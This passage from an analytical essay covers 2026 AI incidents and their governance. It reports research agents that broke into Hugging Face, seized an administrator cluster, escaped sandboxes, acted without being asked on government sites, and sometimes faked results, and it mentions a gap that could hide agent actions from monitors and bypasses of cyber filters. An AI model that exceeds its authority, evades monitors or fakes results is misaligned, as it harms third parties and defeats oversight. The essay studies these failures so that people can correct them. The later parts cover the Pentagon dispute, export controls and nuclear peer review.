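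On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later another alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own network and had gained administrator control of a research cluster. Staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among the agents' files, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

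OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents, four days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. It told Hugging Face the same day and announced its involvement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). But Hugging Face's records confirmed the connection. If the victim had been a smaller company with worse logs, it might never have found out who had attacked it, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

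### What the reports fault

OpenAI's technical report identifies three problems besides the containment. The company had monitored the models' reasoning mainly when employees used coding agents, and much less during research runs. Nobody had defined which kinds of agent behavior had to be escalated, and it was unclear who could order a run to stop. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

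OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's estimate of its own new system's performance on a case it had already studied. If the estimate is right, OpenAI had the basic technique but had mostly used it elsewhere. Money may help explain this. The expanded system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and a less careful competitor can spend that money on its next model.

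Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the report as finding that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The public still lacks an outsider's account of why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the scope, which left out the earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text.

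The three took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They wrote that, while drafting, they had kept in mind that a bad experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing in the report reads like a favor to OpenAI. However, although independent people have described how the agents behaved, the only account of OpenAI's own conduct comes from OpenAI.

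A reader commenting online on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, and wanted the law to require this if the companies wouldn't volunteer. METR has since made a similar request, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. By then METR had counted 44 cases, across the major developers, of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping from tests or faking results.

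### Anthropic, Medicare and a shared contractor

Anthropic had similar accidents. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic found the breaches by reviewing its own logs, which is to its credit, but the evidence had been there for weeks or months. In September it disclosed a fourth case.

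Another OpenAI agent had entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten days later. It had told Hugging Face within hours in July, so it was able to report quickly. OpenAI may have needed time to confirm what had happened, because it was searching a huge volume of old agent activity, but it could have warned the government before finishing its investigation.

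In late September OpenAI said that it was reviewing what its agents had done on US government websites over the summer. On the Education Department's site, agents found developer keys for accessing government data, but they collected only public information. In another case, agents published already public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission without being asked. The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов* adds that Transluce, a research lab, found stray agent activity on other federal and state sites, though some of that activity can't be firmly attributed to OpenAI.

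| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | August | 10 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from the victim, 21 July from OpenAI |
| US government websites (OpenAI) | Summer | By 25 September | 25 September |
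| Internet access during training (OpenAI) | 20 September | 20 September, on OpenAI's dates | By 25 September |

Meta and Google have also had cases, and the two companies shared a testing contractor. This weakness is different from OpenAI's. A developer with excellent procedures can still give a dangerous model to a supplier whose test systems leak, and one careless supplier can expose several developers at once. The Atomic Energy Commission learned a similar lesson at NUMEC, where the security of the government's uranium depended on the contractor's record-keeping.

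By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Most of these incidents may have been trivial, but the number suggests that Hugging Face was the worst case of a common problem and that OpenAI had been unaware of most of it.

### The pauses

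OpenAI stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. In August it announced a wider pause. For two weeks it did no reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) on the latest models it meant to sell, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI said it wanted time for its safeguards to catch up, and cited both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the Critical level in cyber.

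It also introduced a rule that would have mattered on 27 June, when doubt was treated as a reason to carry on. Staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they're expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI noted that its August pause did not halt all research. It restarted its largest run on 28 August and six days later began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model it had just rated Critical.

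On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reports differ on when this pause began. The Insider, citing NBC News, reports that OpenAI made the decision hours after the disclosure about government websites on Friday 25 September. But according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI says it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause started, which puts the start on 20 September. Perhaps the company stopped some work at once and widened the pause later in the week.

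During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents escaped from their sandboxes, the sealed-off computers meant to hold them, and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses they found, and that they found no way out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit. METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

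OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving the model was the most expensive step OpenAI took, because a company that shelves a product loses sales as well as research time. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

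Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted its external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The training pauses at both companies, including those of two weeks and 11 days, were short even for an industry whose leaders are a few months apart.

### Learning or only reaction

Some observers consider these events fairly ordinary. IANS, a firm that advises corporate security teams, described the Hugging Face case as a failure of incident response, with gaps in monitoring and governance, in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Many companies have ignored an alert, given a test system too much access, or left nobody clearly in charge of shutting things down. OpenAI has promised stricter separation between systems, less standing access, better logs and clearer responsibilities. The repairs fit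 the view that the failures were ordinary, because a security consultant could have recommended most of them ten years ago.

Cotra disagrees. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we'll get. The ordinary explanation leaves out the strangest fact, that the intruders were the company's own product. Hundreds of agents with separate tasks divided up the work, found unknown flaws, and kept going for days without a person directing them. Better alerts would have stopped them sooner, but the lack of such alerts doesn't explain why the training produced agents that did this.

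OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. That may be right, but this description is also more comfortable for OpenAI because it draws attention to how powerful the models are rather than to the people who restarted the tests on 7 July.

Both explanations seem true as far as they go, or at least compatible, since the agents behaved in a new way while the company made familiar mistakes. The familiarity of those mistakes shouldn't reassure anyone, though. If a company misses familiar kinds of warning while its models are developing unfamiliar abilities, that's a reason to trust it with less.

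There is some evidence that OpenAI has learned from the July break-in. It took eight days from the start of that break-in to raise the alert that exposed it. In September, by its own dates, it caught the problem and began to pause the same day, and the agents got much less far. The 30-minute rule and the attacks on its own systems are also consistent with a company trying to find the next failure before the agents do.

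But each of these steps followed an incident, and the August repairs didn't prevent the one in September. The Medicare delay came after the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI had strong reason to act quickly. A better sign of learning would be a run that staff stopped on a weak early signal, even though stopping it disrupted their work and brought no visible benefit. Outsiders would rarely hear about such a case unless evaluators were embedded in the company.

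### Thieves and the weights

An agent that escapes from a test can do damage, but OpenAI can switch it off, which nobody can do with a stolen copy of the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, defines five levels of security by the attackers each could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
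| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project concerns level 5, because he expects China to make theft a top priority. For biological weapons, the lower levels matter too. A terrorist group doesn't need the newest model if an older one is good enough, and it could benefit if criminals stole a model's weights and sold them or posted them online.

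RAND's scale ranks attackers by their people and money, and AI is changing how much of each an attack requires. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents did in a weekend what would once have taken a skilled team. If a small gang can rent similar agents, it could carry out an attack that RAND would have placed at level 3 or 4 with a level 2 budget. A company that met a given level in 2024 may need stronger defenses to meet it now.

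Outsiders cannot easily establish how secure the laboratories were. The best-known attempt is *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI risks. They interviewed laboratory staff, data center operators and national security officials, and concluded that the leading AI data centers were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. A former OpenAI researcher told them about security flaws at the company, including one that went unfixed for months after staff reported it on an internal message channel. OpenAI told TIME that the claims appeared outdated.

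Most of Gladstone's sources are anonymous, and the firm sells advice about AI danger, so it has an interest in finding danger. People who leave a company unhappy also tend to remember its worst habits. But the researcher's story looks more plausible after 2026 because it resembles OpenAI's own account of May and June. In both, somebody noticed the problem, but the news didn't reach anyone who acted on it.

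OpenAI says it is now tightening control over access to its weights. Its handling of the research model shows why this is difficult. By 23 July the company had reportedly shut down everything using that family of models and locked up the weights. On 29 July it found another checkpoint, a saved copy from the same family, still in use. Nobody had stolen the checkpoint, but its discovery shows that OpenAI lacked a complete inventory of its copies, which it needs to secure them all.

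Anthropic does not claim that its ASL-3 protections cover sophisticated insiders. It delayed training a new model in the autumn, which suggests that it takes theft seriously and that its security wasn't yet good enough for the model it wanted to build.

### Customers who break the rules

Most people who misuse a model don't need to steal it, because they can open an account. Anthropic estimated in its prospectus that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers violating its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* calculates that this comes to between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion for January to September.

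The violations include reselling access without permission and using Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, such as Russia, so this shouldn't be read as billions of dollars of weapons work. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* explains that since 2025 the rules have also excluded companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever they operate. A programmer in Moscow who buys access from a reseller to help fix a website is breaking the terms, and so is a Chinese-owned company in Singapore that uses Claude for its accounts.

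Even a perfectly accurate figure would reveal little about weapons, because it counts money rather than people. If 100 would-be poisoners each paid $200 a month for nine months, they would bring in $180,000, or about 0.0005% of Anthropic's revenue for the period. The share of revenue from rule-breaking could fall to almost nothing while all 100 kept their accounts.

It does show that Anthropic often doesn't know who its customers are until after they have paid. The company says that finding and blocking violators takes time, and that it keeps receiving their money until it does. It is plainly trying. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. It tightened its checks in August and September 2026, and many Russian users lost their accounts in October. But customer checks are one of the safeguards meant to limit a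 model's more dangerous uses to people with a good reason for them. Vetting a few organizations for Mythos is much easier than checking millions of ordinary users, and a reseller can defeat the ordinary checks by letting a stranger use an approved account.

Of the violators, rival laboratories matter most for weapons. Mint thinks the figure probably includes some that train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice known as distillation. A rival that does this pays Anthropic for the answers and gets some of Claude's ability without the weights, and it doesn't have to copy the filters. If it then publishes its model, people whom Anthropic would never have accepted as customers can download it. Anthropic's filters should keep the most dangerous biology out of the answers, but the rival's model would still learn general skill at planning experiments and solving technical problems.

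## Anthropic's two disputes with the US government in 2026

The US government is also one of Anthropic's customers, and in 2026 two of its departments objected to the limits Anthropic set on its models. The Pentagon thought Anthropic restricted Claude too much, and tried to shut the company out of military work when it refused to loosen those limits. In June, the Commerce Department decided that two new Anthropic models needed tighter restrictions, and issued an order that took them off the market.

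### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and seem to have been happy with it. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones. They allowed work on foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude and had no technical way to enforce these two limits, which existed only in the contract.

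In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put defense orders first.

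Amodei refused two days later in a public statement, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly on practical grounds. He thought they might prove critical one day, but that current models weren't reliable enough to run them. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

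At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like Hegseth's six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing, both do business with the military.

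OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei dismissed its safeguards as "safety theater", but he had just lost the business to a rival, so this isn't strong evidence about the contract. Google, OpenAI and xAI already held similar Pentagon agreements, which gave Hegseth three substitutes. Some employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

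### The supply-chain label

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress wrote the first in 2010, when it feared that suppliers might hide malicious code in military systems. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national-security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. The secretary may keep a supplier that poses this risk out of such systems, but he must first determine in writing that nothing less intrusive would work and explain to Congress what else he considered. The law gives him no power over other agencies, or over business between his contractors and the supplier that is unrelated to those systems.

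The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a similar purpose but slightly different wording, and that difference later decided one of the cases. Hegseth made determinations under both laws on 3 March. Anthropic sued on 9 March, in California over the first law and in the federal appeals court in Washington over the second.

By then the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had moved to drop Claude. Within days, the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons had also spread to nuclear security. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

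On 26 March Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in the California case. On 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against managing how the military gets AI during a war. The United States had been fighting Iran since shortly after the dispute began.

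### Two courts and two answers

On 27 August, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei. Pentagon rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, presumably so that it doesn't come from someone involved in a commercial dispute.

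Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it can't access a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence against this, dropped Michael's claim, and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other companies' models. The remaining concern was that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic, largely because of the company's public statements.

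Michael had a better complaint about Anthropic's limits. He said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to go past one. If they did, it's easy to see why an officer would object. But that would be a reason not to sign a contract, not a reason to use the supply-chain law, which is about sabotage. Lin found that Hegseth had gone beyond the law, denied Anthropic due process and punished it for criticizing the government. She also cited an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying "we are very close here" on a new contract. The email suggests that Michael did not suspect Anthropic of sabotage. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from another company.

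The Washington court instead upheld the designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account of the ruling, explains that the 2018 law also covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" the software. The majority decided that this did not require malice. It was enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory supply altered updates. The judges excused the lack of warning because of the war. They also found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failed negotiations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

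Both courts could be right about the statutes, since the wording differs, but their conclusions about Hegseth's motive are incompatible, and Lin has the stronger case. Hegseth announced his decision in a post accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", three days before Michael wrote the memo justifying it. The majority's worry that a model might refuse to cooperate in combat is more reasonable than Michael's original claim, because AI models do sometimes refuse requests unexpectedly. But that is true of every company's models, including those the Pentagon bought instead.

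Steptoe notes that the judges in the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to be a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin doesn't describe the questions, but the most likely cause is a filter against biological weapons, since the agency studies infectious disease. If so, the judges treated a safeguard that blocked slightly too much as evidence that the company was a security risk, and another AI company could reasonably conclude that it should filter less.

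Seventeen former national-security officials made a broader version of this point in October. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Most of the signatories the article names served under Democratic presidents, but the group also includes officials from Republican administrations.

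For now, government contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in federal work, report it, and stop using it if the Pentagon tells them to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer questions how far the ruling goes, asking whether a logistics company that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection is also a supply-chain risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one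 to succeed because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No news of a decision had appeared by early December.

Michael hadn't softened either. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, he said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, which goes well beyond the two uses in dispute. He may have been thinking of Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms. The Pentagon had used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, so for a time it relied on Claude while considering it too risky to buy.

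### The export-control order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a smaller group of customers. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

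The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic couldn't reliably tell them apart from everyone else. Many people use Claude through other companies' software, which forwards their requests without including their nationality. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for all customers the same day. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Officials were apparently worried that people could bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used the model to get information about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article that discloses Andrew Ng's seat on Amazon's board. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor software flaws that were already public, and that other available models could find similar ones without a bypass. It also complained that the government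 had cited national security without specifying its concern, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports.

Anthropic wanted to sell the model, so its view that the problem was minor shouldn't settle the matter. Seven weeks later it disclosed that Mythos 5 was among the models that had broken into real organizations during badly configured tests. Nothing suggests that officials knew this in June, but it was reasonable for them to worry about the model's hacking ability. They didn't publish their evidence, though, so outsiders can't tell whether this particular bypass was serious.

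On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Fable 5 became available again the next day, with new filters that block some cyber requests and pass others to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also made several promises, which Bove (2026) lists in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The company would let the government test new frontier models before release, and it would assign its own research teams to security work with federal officials. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it would develop a common scale for how serious a bypass is and a shared plan for responding to one. Some of these promises are useful. A common scale, for example, might have shortened the argument about whether Amazon's finding was minor.

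Within days, some users complained that Fable 5, with its new filters, was refusing basic biology questions and more of their coding work, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Anthropic said it would try to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests.

### How well the government used its power

The Commerce Department got a frontier model off the market three days after its release, which shows that the government can move fast. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, spent years sending NUMEC suggestions about its missing uranium. The Commerce Department's speed weakens Aschenbrenner's case for a government project, which depends partly on regulation being too slow.

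Its legal authority was less clear. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, partly by nationality, but a trick that defeats a filter works regardless of the user's nationality. It's also debatable whether someone in Paris who types a question into Claude has received an export, because the weights stay on computers that Anthropic or its cloud suppliers control. No court ruled on any of this before the department lifted the order. Politico reported that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, as Bove notes, and that Amodei resisted. Perhaps officials wanted the model off the market and used export law because it was the quickest way to do that.

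The order was also poorly targeted. If Ball is right that foreigners make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier labs, it cut off access to the model for many of the people who might have repaired the filter. Anthropic says US government testers had examined Fable 5 before launch. If so, either they missed the bypass or officials later took a small one too seriously. In the Pentagon dispute, Michael was wrong about whether Anthropic could reach into military systems, an error an engineer could have quickly corrected. Both departments seem to have made their decisions before establishing the technical facts.

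On due process, the Commerce Department has a better excuse than the Pentagon. Officials who suspect a dangerous vulnerability in a publicly available model may need to act before they explain why. Hegseth had no such emergency, since Anthropic had offered to keep supplying Claude while the Pentagon found a replacement. But 18 days was long enough for Commerce to write down its reasons, and Anthropic complained that it still hadn't seen them when it switched the models off.

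A related problem with the settlement is that Anthropic was under commercial pressure. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that the threat of another shutdown could have hindered the sale. A company in that position will promise a good deal to get its product back, whatever the law requires. Anthropic's promises also didn't bind its competitors, although OpenAI let the government see its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recommends a predictable process in which companies know the standards beforehand. This would help the public as well as companies, because people could check whether officials had applied the standards or made a private bargain.

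### The imaginary bomb-maker

Erik Torenberg's *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026) presents the Pentagon's side as a thought experiment. Torenberg works for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in the weapons maker Anduril and in two of Anthropic's competitors for Pentagon work, OpenAI and xAI. The firm could therefore profit if Anthropic lost.

Torenberg imagines that in 1945 a private company, the McBombalds Corporation, has built the atomic bomb. President Truman wants to buy two bombs to end the war with Japan without an invasion. The company offers a demonstration over an uninhabited area but won't allow an attack on a city. Any bomb it ships will have a switch that disarms it near a population center, but the company will keep its own arsenal without this limit. Torenberg admits that Truman's best answer isn't obvious, but he thinks anyone who objects to the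 government having such a weapon has to explain why somebody else deserves it more.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, writes that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have every incentive to destroy it. He accepts that current models are obviously not that powerful, and his more immediate objection is that nobody elected Amodei.

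That objection is strong. Few people would want a chief executive to decide which wars their country may fight, and Amodei agrees that military decisions belong to the government. He has made the comparison with nuclear material himself.

But the comparison with McBombalds favors the Pentagon's case in two ways. Anthropic, unlike McBombalds, has no switch that disarms its product on military systems. McBombalds is also the only company with a bomb, while Hegseth had three other suppliers. If Anthropic alone could provide something the country needed to survive, its refusal would amount to a veto, and the case for overriding it would be much stronger.

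DuPont was once in a somewhat similar position. It set terms before it agreed to make plutonium and left in 1946, but it had no say over where the bomb was dropped. Nobody treated it as an enemy for wanting to leave. This history supports the government's position on who decides how to use a weapon and Anthropic's position on whether a supplier may decline the work.

Ball, who signed a brief supporting Anthropic, reaches a similar position without relying on history. In the passages that Noahpinion quotes, he agrees that private firms shouldn't try to set policy for the military, and that the military probably shouldn't accept contract terms that do so. But the Biden and Trump administrations had both accepted them. He thinks the Pentagon should have cancelled the contract and said why. He argues that by threatening to ruin Anthropic instead, the Pentagon told every company that the government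 can take its property whenever it wants.

Anthropic's refusal made the disagreement public, but a supplier is a weak check on a government. OpenAI had a deal within hours, and a company can change its terms whenever it likes. Anthropic's new safety policy, which no longer included the promise to pause, took effect on 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth. A law would better protect Americans who don't want the government to buy their location records and feed them to an AI model.

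The Pentagon's threats were also a poor substitute for law, because threatening a company's unrelated business can force it to supply the military without anyone having to show that the law allows it. If Congress thinks AI companies must supply the military without limits, it can require that, and the companies can challenge the requirement in court. Using the Defense Production Act would at least have meant relying on a law about compelling supply, though judges might have decided that it doesn't reach this far.

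The bomb comparison fits some of Claude's abilities better than others. A bomb has one purpose, while Claude writes software, does accounts and, by Anthropic's own rating, could help a beginner make a known biological or chemical weapon. The Pentagon dispute involved surveillance and targeting, which are important but don't make Claude comparable to a bomb. The June order concerned hacking, which some writers count among weapons of mass destruction, so the comparison gives the government a decent argument for deciding who may use the model. That argument would be stronger if the worry were a pathogen, but the comparison doesn't justify an order without reasons in either case.

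The nuclear comparison also creates difficulties for both sides. If officials believed that frontier models were like atomic bombs, they wouldn't let several companies sell them to millions of people, and they wouldn't have accepted a better filter as the solution in June. Anthropic can't compare powerful AI to nuclear material and also expect the government to treat its terms of service like those of any other software company.

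## How US nuclear operators police one another

AI developers understand their technology better than the officials who pressed Anthropic in 2026, so some people want the companies to supervise one another. Supporters usually cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a model. The companies that run American nuclear power stations have inspected each other through INPO since shortly after 1979. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organizational disasters at the University of Bath, calls the nuclear industry a blueprint in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*.

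In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a fairly minor cooling fault. The whole industry suffered, though only one company ran the plant. Bhardwaj reports that public support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Rees called his 1994 account of what followed *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin the owners of the best. An executive quoted by Claims Journal (2010) said "we sink or swim together".

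### Inspections, ratings and insurance

INPO's members include every company that operates or builds a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), there were 27 of them in 2007, and their chief executives held 12 of the 14 seats on its board. Members paid most of its $81.6 million budget.

About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 INPO staff and employees of rival operators visits each plant. They watch people work, put control-room crews through simulated emergencies, and look for bad habits and faulty equipment. The team then rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). INPO writes its standards with the industry and sets them above the legal minimum.

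INPO gives the rating privately to the company's chief executive. Once a year, the chief executives meet in a closed session and see a ranking from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Executives near the bottom have to face peers who run the same kind of plant and can recognize a bad excuse.

Operators with poor ratings face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Members let their shared insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), read INPO's reports and look for problems that might make a plant harder to insure. A poor rating can raise the plant's premium. INPO can also suspend a member, which would make insurance difficult to get, but by 2007 it had never done so.

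Between visits, members report details of equipment failures and mistakes to INPO, which circulates the lessons. Members agree not to use this information to gain a commercial advantage.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can fine a company or close a reactor, but the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't. INPO encourages plants to let NRC staff read its evaluations on site. If INPO finds a defect that the law requires a company to report, it must make sure the NRC hears about it.

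The public doesn't see INPO's reports. Secrecy probably makes managers more candid, because they needn't worry that their admissions will appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, but it leaves outsiders with little way to judge how well INPO does its job. In 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen compared INPO's evaluations of 56 facilities with the NRC's and reported numerous disparities. The NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, responded with a review of the comparison for one facility, Davis-Besse in Ohio.

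### Pressure on the owner of Peach Bottom

The best-documented case of INPO forcing a change occurred at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a long letter that Austin (1988), president of the Philadelphia Electric Company, passed on to the NRC.

INPO's team found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the company's top executives. A year later, INPO rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive and went to see him privately. In October 1986, INPO found some improvement and changed the rating from 5 to 4.

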